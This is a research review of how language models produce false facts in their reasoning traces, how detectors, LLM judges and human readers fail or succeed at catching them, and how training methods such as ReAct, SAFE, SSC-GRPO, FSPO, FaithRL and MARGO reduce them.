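Some detectors read a model's activations instead of its text. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, built one in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning trace, and the researchers record the activations just before the answer begins.
2. They make small random changes to these activations and have the model write an answer from each changed version.
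3. They note which of the new answers agree with the original.
4. They train a small additional network to move the activations for agreeing answers closer together and those for disagreeing answers further apart. A standard detector then uses the output of this network.

After training, the detector needs only the original answer and its activations. It scored 86.64% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 19.79% better than with unprocessed activations.

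This method also relies on the idea that false answers are less stable than true ones. Zhang and colleagues define stability as the probability that the answer stays the same after a small random change to the activations. They prove a limit on the detector's error rate:

**error rate ≤ C(1 − η) + e**

Here *C* is a constant, and η is how often the network places an agreeing answer closer to the original than a disagreeing one. The last term, *e*, is the lowest error rate possible using stability alone. Training can increase η but doesn't affect *e*. If a model's false answers are as stable as its true ones, *e* is large and the limit guarantees very little.

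The method evaluates only the final answer, not each fact in the trace. It also requires access to activations, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models.

#### Which causes each method can catch

The entries in this table follow from how the methods work, and most have not had a direct test.

| Cause of the false fact | Repeated samples | Asking separately | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
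| The model doesn't know and guesses | Likely to catch it if the guesses vary | May catch it, but the model may guess again | Likely to catch it if the guess is unstable |
| The model has learned a falsehood | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely if the detector relies on stability |
| Misleading text in the question | Unlikely, because every sample has the same question | Likely | Unclear |
| Defence of an answer already given | Possible, if the invented support varies | Likely | Unclear |

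A search for outside evidence can catch errors from any of these causes, as long as the evidence exists and the search finds it.

### Is the detector judging the reasoning or the answer?

#### Reasoning can hide signs of uncertainty

In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model was asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It gave the same wrong answer, "during the summer", with and without a chain of thought. With the chain of thought, the detector's hallucination score fell from high to average.

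They then tested three kinds of step-by-step prompting on four models, most of them small, using eight detectors, four sets of tasks and two ways of scoring answers. Detection got worse in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. Even if the prompting made no difference, detection would get worse by chance in about half of them, so this is only modest evidence of a general problem.

Cheng and colleagues got clearer results on multiple-choice questions, where the detector was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. On one set of science questions, a chain of thought raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the detector's AUROC from 86.0% to 77.4%.

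Some of that fall may have come from a change in which answers were wrong. If reasoning mostly corrected low-confidence answers, the remaining errors would be the high-confidence ones, which are harder to detect.

Performance fell most for detectors that relied on the model's own assessment, and less for methods that compared repeated samples. In the Walter Matthau case, the model's stated certainty in its wrong answer could rise from 0.2 to 1.0 after it wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia.

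#### Changing only the final answer

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested whether detectors depend on the final answer by altering it and leaving the reasoning alone. In the FORCE test, they replaced the final answer in every trace with the correct one, and in the REMOVE test, they deleted the steps that announced the answer. Detectors still had to identify which traces had originally ended in a wrong answer, which they should have been able to do if they used the reasoning.

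They ran eight detectors on four sets of reasoning problems, with ten traces per problem from each of five models. One detector counts how often the same answer recurs, so it fell to exactly 50% in every FORCE test, where all the answers were identical. More surprisingly, RACE, which is supposed to assess the reasoning as well as the answer, scored 24% under FORCE and 59% under REMOVE on difficult science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B. A score of 24% means that RACE usually rated traces with originally correct answers as more suspicious than those with originally wrong answers.

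The researchers also introduced their own detector, TRACT, which measures features of the wording, such as whether hedging increases through the trace and whether separate traces use similar vocabulary near the end. On the same science questions, TRACT scored 57% to 74% under FORCE and 57% to 79% under REMOVE, depending on the model. This stability is partly built in, because TRACT first discards the steps that announce the answer.

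TRACT doesn't check facts, so a confident, well-organised trace could name the wrong album for "21 Guns" without raising its score. The two tests wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they count a trace as correct whenever its original answer was right, even if the trace contains a false fact.

#### Fluent reasoning can persuade a judge

Language models often judge other models' answers. Tu and colleagues had several models judge 500 short factual answers from Qwen3-8B, first without its reasoning and then with it. Only 23.2% of the answers were right.

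| Judge | Correct verdicts: answer only | Correct verdicts: with reasoning | Answers accepted: answer only | Answers accepted: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Seeing the reasoning led the weakest of these judges to accept many more wrong answers, but it helped the two strongest reject them. However, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 76.8% of the time. Of these four judges, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right more often than that, and only when it saw the reasoning. Even then, it rejected about 44% of the right answers.

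The researchers also inserted four irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers without these sentences, 18.4% when all four were true, and 23.4% when all four were false. Adding the sentences therefore affected GPT-4o's acceptance rate more than whether they were true. For Qwen3-8B, false sentences led to a lower acceptance rate than true ones, 47.6% compared with 61.0%.

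### How well do models find errors in physics solutions?

The 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected allow a better test, because they have separate labels for wrong answers and reasoning errors. Eight models looked for errors without seeing the correct answer. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of error-free solutions they passed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

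| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Error-free solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |

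Claude Fable 5 had the best score, flagging 82 solutions, of which only about five had no error. DeepSeek V4 Flash found almost every flawed solution, but only because it flagged nearly every solution. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its score may understate what it can do.

The models' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when they were given the correct answer. This helped them find errors in solutions with wrong answers (a rise of 0.299), but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 flawed solutions that had right answers (a change of −0.083, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.196 to +0.030).

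A simple program could flag every solution whose answer differed from the correct one, without reading any reasoning. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 errors in solutions with right answers. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, higher than Claude Fable 5 achieved without the correct answer.

Locating the exact error was harder than detecting that there was one. On average, the models identified the first false step in 26.1% of flawed solutions without the correct answer and in 37.9% with it. When given the correct answer, they were also more likely to flag a step after the first error, perhaps because they were working backwards from the solution's wrong answer.

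These results may not hold for false facts about people and events, because the errors were mostly in physics and mathematics, where a model can often redo a calculation.

### Do human readers notice?

Park and colleagues gave 800 people the same task as their six models. Each participant read one moral judgment about a situation described in text and a picture, along with the reasoning behind it, and then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some rationales had no errors, while others had an invented detail, a contradiction or a missing step.

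Participants flagged 66.3% of the rationales with an invented detail and 15.5% of the clean ones. They missed about a third of the invented details, even though they were asked to look for errors and could compare the reasoning with the text and picture. Readers would probably do worse with a false fact they would have to look up, such as a wrong name for Greenhill's father.

Participants also flagged rationales written in a hedged tone more often (50.4%) than those in a confident tone (40.5%). Across all error types, participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost the same as the 3.23 for reasoning without errors. Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99.

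Readers who can't check the facts may still try to judge the answer from the reasoning. In a smaller study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Another group, who also saw the model's full reasoning trace, accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. The traces made people more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the 15-point difference for right answers is uncertain.

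## What reduces false facts in rationales, and do the answers improve?

Looking facts up, checking steps one at a time, and rewarding different things in training can each make rationales more truthful, but the answers don't always improve. In an early experiment, lookups removed almost all fabrication from a model's reasoning but slightly lowered the accuracy of its answers. Several newer methods have raised accuracy by a few points, but their developers did not count the false facts that remained in the reasoning.

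### Looking facts up while reasoning

A model that can look facts up has less need to guess them. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave PaLM-540B, a now-obsolete model, three commands. It could fetch the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. The model repeatedly wrote a thought, issued a command and read the result. On the Greenhill question, a model with these commands could have looked for an article about Greenhill instead of naming his father from memory.

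The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought on HotpotQA, without supplying any passages. They sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled the reasoning by hand:

| | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with fabricated reasoning or facts | 14% | 6% |
| Wrong answers: fabrication | 56% | 0% |
| Wrong answers: faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
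| Wrong answers: unhelpful search results | Not applicable | 23% |
| Wrong answers: correct, but not an exact match for the reference | 28% | 29% |
| Accuracy on the full test | 29.4% | 27.4% |

When these shares are weighted by accuracy, about 44% of all chain-of-thought outputs and 2% of ReAct outputs contain fabricated reasoning. Yet ReAct was two points less accurate. It often got stuck repeating the same thought and command, and it had trouble recovering when a search returned nothing useful.

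The 2% is probably too low because each wrong answer received only one label, so an answer in the "faulty reasoning" row could also contain a false fact. The difference between 14% and 6% is only seven answers versus three, which could be chance, but the fall from 56% to 0% is much too large to be chance.

According to the labels, fabrication was four times as common among wrong chain-of-thought answers as among right ones. This ratio is within the range for Ishii and colleagues' general samples.

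Lookups did raise accuracy on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. ReAct got 60.9% right, compared with 56.3% for chain of thought. Yao and colleagues point out that a supported claim and a refuted one may differ only in a small detail, so having the exact fact matters more there.

Combining lookups with memory gave the best results. On HotpotQA, taking the most common answer from 21 chains of thought scored 33.4%, and using ReAct first, then falling back on that vote when ReAct failed to finish, scored 35.1%. ReAct's weakness also came partly from having only a few examples to imitate. After training on 3,000 successful examples, the smaller PaLM models did better with ReAct than with any of the three alternatives.

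There seems to be no similar hand-labelled comparison for current models with search. *SAFE*, which is mainly about questions that combine facts from several supplied passages, reports a more limited test. The researchers removed one necessary passage, and three small open-weight models answered 44.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 85.8% when a separate model could detect the gap and write a search query, and the system added three passages from the search.

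About one answer in seven was still wrong. A model that finds the right text can still misuse it. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had all the necessary passages and still got 13% and 15% of the questions wrong. One of the smaller models was asked whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. Both are in Canada, but the model placed Lake Eden in New York because another passage described a place there called Eden.

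### Checking and revising before the answer

The simplest way to catch false facts in a rationale is to have the model criticise and revise its own work. Self-Refine, an early method, does this without extra training. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tried it on small reasoning models that answered questions from a passage. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the share of answers that the passage supported rose from 66.2% to 67.6%, while accuracy, measured by an F1 score based on words shared with the reference answer, fell from 44.9 to 44.6. Qwen3-1.7B changed just as little. Only the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, became noticeably more accurate.

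*SAFE* uses a separate verifier instead, and checks each step before the model builds on it:

1. The model writes one step, which either takes a single fact from a passage or draws a conclusion from earlier steps.
2. The verifier compares the step with the passages and the reasoning so far. If it finds an error, it names the type, explains the problem and gives an instruction for fixing it.
3. The model rewrites the step, with up to three retries.
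4. The accepted step stays in the context, and the model writes the next one, up to a limit of ten.

The verifier is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 11,500 example reasoning steps. To make the faulty ones, the researchers had a larger model insert errors into correct reasoning and write feedback to correct them. In the Lake Eden case, the verifier caught a mistake that the model had approved when checking its own reasoning, and pointed to the passage that places the lake in Alberta.

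The table shows average accuracy for five models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each set:

| Question set | No checking | Model checks itself | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 80.8% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| MuSiQue | 63.9% | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

Self-checking can add errors as well as miss them. One question asked for the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city. The city is Tucson, but the self-checker accepted Phoenix. When the passages did not give Phoenix's population, the checker advised using external sources, and the model then attributed a figure to the US Census Bureau, although it had no access to census data.

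The average for self-checking may even be too high. In the main results, self-checking raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.3%. When a different language model graded the answers, self-checking lowered Llama's accuracy from 63.8% to 56.2%. The different grader is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, since the scores without self-checking barely changed.

The separate verifier improved the answers, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing false facts. About 64% of the errors it flagged were procedural, such as repeating a step or going off topic. Its instructions also helped more than its explanations. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% with explanations alone, and 85.4% with either instructions alone or both. An instruction can identify the next fact to look for and the passage that contains it, so the verifier may be doing part of the reasoning. That would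 also explain why all five models, which started between 67% and 81%, ended up between 84% and 86%.

The researchers didn't count the false statements left in the accepted rationales. They also removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each test set for which they couldn't find a complete chain of evidence, so a verifier might do worse on ordinary questions. For the two newer models, the gain over no checking was about three points (nine or ten questions out of 300).

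### Rewarding the answer alone

A verifier has to run for every question, whereas training changes the model once. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that training with an outcome reward can also reinforce false facts in traces that end in a right answer.

Nie and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, a method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same question, and tested it on questions about news articles. As training went on, the articles supported more of the model's answers but fewer of its complete chains of thought. Before training, the articles supported 67% of the answers, but only 6% of the chains contained no unsupported sentence. When the researchers counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39% of the chains were fully supported.

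An unsupported statement behind a right answer could still lead to an unsupported answer on another question. The researchers tested this by having GPT-5.2 write new questions about such statements, and the model that had made the statements gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers kept only the question that produced the most errors out of five for each example. GRPO training that rewarded only answers reduced the rate to 47%, even though it made the reasoning chains worse.

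### Scoring a step against other attempts

Hu and colleagues propose SSC-GRPO, which uses a model's repeated attempts to find suspect steps. They had estimated that nearly 70% of wrong answers in their mathematical test came from errors the model could avoid when asked about the step separately. If so, the model's other attempts should often contain the correct step.

The model makes eight attempts at a question, and the software splits each one into steps. The model being trained then judges every step against each of the other seven attempts. An attempt that supports the step counts as +1, one that contradicts it as −1, and one that does neither as 0. Attempts with the right final answer have a weight of 0.8, and those with a wrong answer 0.2:

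**step score = sum of (weight × verdict) over the other attempts**

In one step, a model gives the sum of the proper divisors of 220 as 304 instead of 284. Suppose that, of seven other attempts, three reach the right answer and contradict this step, one reaches a wrong answer and agrees with it, and three don't mention the sum. The step's score is then 3 × (−0.8) + 0.2 = −2.2.

The score then adjusts how strongly training reinforces or discourages the words in that step. In ordinary GRPO, every word in an attempt has the same advantage, positive for a relatively successful attempt and negative for an unsuccessful one. SSC-GRPO multiplies the advantage by:

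**1 ± 0.05 × (step score − average step score in the attempt) / standard deviation of those scores**

The sign matches that of the advantage, and the multiplier stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If the false sum is two standard deviations below average and the attempt fails, its multiplier is 1.1, so training discourages it 10% more than the average step.

In a successful attempt, the multiplier is 0.9, so training still reinforces the false step, only 10% less than an average one. Even at the 0.8 limit, the method can only weaken the reward for a false step in a successful attempt, not turn it into a penalty. Larger adjustments seem risky. When the researchers raised the 0.05 to 0.2, accuracy fell on all four mathematics tests.

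The method also depends on false steps varying between attempts. If the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it in most attempts, the false step gets a high score. Detectors that rely on repeated samples miss such errors, but training with this method would reinforce them.

#### What the results show

Hu and colleagues averaged scores over four mathematics tests and three tests of factual accuracy. Of the competing methods, SEED-GRPO had the highest average. It adjusts whole attempts according to how much their meanings vary.

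| Model | Before training | GRPO | SEED-GRPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.9 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.8 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 37.0 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 45.5 |

The gain over GRPO was between 1.7 and 3.5 points. About two thirds of the largest gain, for Qwen3-4B-Base, came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The model went from solving 8 of them to 13, where a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. On the three factual tests alone, each model's average gain over GRPO was between 1.3 and 1.6 points.

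There is less evidence that the reasoning became truer. When the researchers repeated their analysis of mathematical errors, the share of problems with errors from interference fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. But that analysis looks for errors only in attempts with a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points, almost exactly as much as these errors fell, so the two figures may largely reflect the same improvement. The comparison was also with the model before training, so plain GRPO might have produced some of the same change.

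The share of steps that agreed with other attempts rose during training too. The method rewards this agreement, which would also rise if the model became more consistent in its mistakes.

### Checking steps against evidence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, use outside evidence to score steps. Their method, FSPO, has an automatic checker compare each sentence with Wikipedia text supplied for the question. A sentence scores +1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward for an attempt is:

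**1 if the answer is right (0 if wrong) + average sentence score**

FSPO then computes the advantage as in GRPO but reverses its sign for some sentences. A contradicted sentence in a successful attempt gets a negative advantage, and a supported sentence in an unsuccessful attempt gets a positive one. For example, if an attempt has an advantage of 1.3, a contradicted sentence in it gets −1.3, whereas under SSC-GRPO it would get at least 1.04.

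The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. On HaluEval, where the model picks the true answer from two options, accuracy rose from 48% to 83%. The starting score was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how to do the task.

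These gains are measured against a model without any reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the factual scoring added. But plots of accuracy during training show FSPO ahead of plain GRPO. Its sentences were also more factual, and its responses were about as long, so the model hadn't simply learned to write less.

Other groups found less benefit. When Hu and colleagues trained three models with FSPO, the average scores were within 1.2 points of GRPO's, higher for two models and lower for the other. Nie and colleagues compared it with GRPO and with their own method, FaithRL, on questions with a supplied passage:

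| Model | Training | Answers supported by the passage | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | FSPO | 90.2% | 69.5 |
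| Qwen3-1.7B | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

GRPO made the DeepSeek model's answers better supported by the passage but less accurate. For Qwen3-1.7B, it lowered support and barely changed accuracy. An answer can be supported by the passage without answering the question.

FaithRL scores sentences too, but it also cuts a chain of thought at the first unsupported sentence and has the model write the rest again. The original and the new version are identical before the cut, so a difference in their rewards mostly affects what comes after it. This second attempt seems to matter more than the sentence scores. Without it, the DeepSeek model's answers were about as well supported as before training (67.2%), although accuracy still rose to 54.3.

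FaithRL has the best evidence that both outcomes improved. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's chains fell from 21% to 8% when the answer was right, and from 41% to 14% when it was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8% to 5% and from 20% to 11%. The researchers measured this with a different checker from the one used in training, so it is less likely that the models had only learned to satisfy the training checker. But these figures measure whether a passage supports each sentence, and a model that has to recall facts from memory may not improve as much.

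### Comparing reasoned answers with direct ones

Reasoning can lead a model away from a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that turning it on for TriviaQA corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers and changed 7.5% from right to wrong. Reasoning may not be responsible for all of the 7.5%, since two runs with the same setting would also differ on some questions. But the traces for the answers that became wrong often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "I'm getting confused".

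For example, Qwen3 correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it responded without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

In mixed-mode advantage regularization (MARGO), the model attempts every training question six times with reasoning and twice without. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. As in GRPO, an attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the average of its group.

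Suppose all six reasoned attempts at the Christmas Island question are wrong and both direct answers are right. If the group contained only reasoned attempts, every reward would be −1, so none would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing. In the mixed group, the average reward is −0.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives −0.5 for each reasoned attempt and +1.5 for each direct answer, before the usual division by the standard deviation.

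More generally, the difference between a reasoned attempt's reward and the group average is:

**(reward − average for reasoned attempts) + 0.25 × (average for reasoned attempts − average for direct answers)**

The 0.25 is the share of direct answers in the group. The last part is negative when direct answers do better and positive when reasoning does better, so training discourages reasoning only on questions where it tends to do worse.

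| Model | Direct answers | With reasoning | With reasoning, after GRPO | With reasoning, after MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3% | 22.8% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.9% | 29.6% |

The gains over GRPO average only 2.2 and 1.7 points across six sets of factual questions, but they appear on every set. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy roughly doubled, although only to 10% and 9%. Reasoning also turned fewer of Qwen3-4B's correct answers into wrong ones on the three sets where the researchers checked this.

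The results depended heavily on the choice of training questions. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which reasoned and direct answers differed clearly in accuracy. When they used randomly selected questions instead, the 4B model's average stayed at about 22.8% after training.

MARGO uses an outcome reward, so it never checks the facts in the reasoning. Better answers might come with fewer false facts, but the researchers didn't measure whether they do.

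### What the improvements cost

#### True sentences that add nothing

Rewarding a model for each true sentence encourages it to write true sentences that add nothing. Nie and colleagues saw this happen and added a penalty for sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one. Padding can also lower the measured rate of false sentences without correcting any of them. If 2 of 10 sentences are false, adding 10 restatements of the question cuts the rate from 20% to 10%.

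A model could also avoid false facts by writing fewer facts of any kind, which could leave out some that would have helped it recall the answer. When training Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL produced about an eighth as much text as GRPO, partly because it reused the sentences before a cut. Accuracy rose, so shorter reasoning did no obvious harm in this case.

#### Guessing or declining to answer

The answer rewards in SSC-GRPO, FSPO and MARGO give no credit for admitting ignorance. In MARGO, "I don't know" would earn −1, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess is the better choice.

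Hu and colleagues mention another method, TruthRL, whose reward treats uncertainty separately from right and wrong answers. If a right answer earned 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, a model would score best by answering only when it had more than a 50% chance of being right. That should reduce wrong answers, but the model would also decline some questions it would have got right.

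#### Dependence on the checker

A checker's mistakes become part of the training. In SSC-GRPO, the model being trained is also the checker, and when it judged that one attempt contradicted another, GPT-4.1 disagreed 24% to 29% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that its verdicts of support were much more reliable, at 95% to 97%. In *SAFE*, average accuracy with the verifier fell by 2.6 points when the verifier's training data included questions without a complete chain of evidence.

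FSPO and FaithRL can score sentences only on questions that come with supporting text, and they treat unsupported sentences differently. If a model correctly adds from memory that Dessau is in Germany and the passage doesn't mention this, FSPO scores the sentence 0, while FaithRL would score it −1, the same as a false statement. FaithRL's penalty makes sense when users want answers based only on a document, but it discourages models from using true background knowledge.

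#### More computing for small gains

SSC-GRPO made each training step 43% to 46% slower than plain GRPO. The verifier in *SAFE* adds computation to every question, with an average of nearly 15 calls to the two models. Storing text the models had already processed avoided most of the repeated computation.

Generating many traces and keeping only those with correct facts takes even more work, because someone has to check every fact in every trace. In the simulation by Gekhman and colleagues, requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 to 1.4 points of accuracy.
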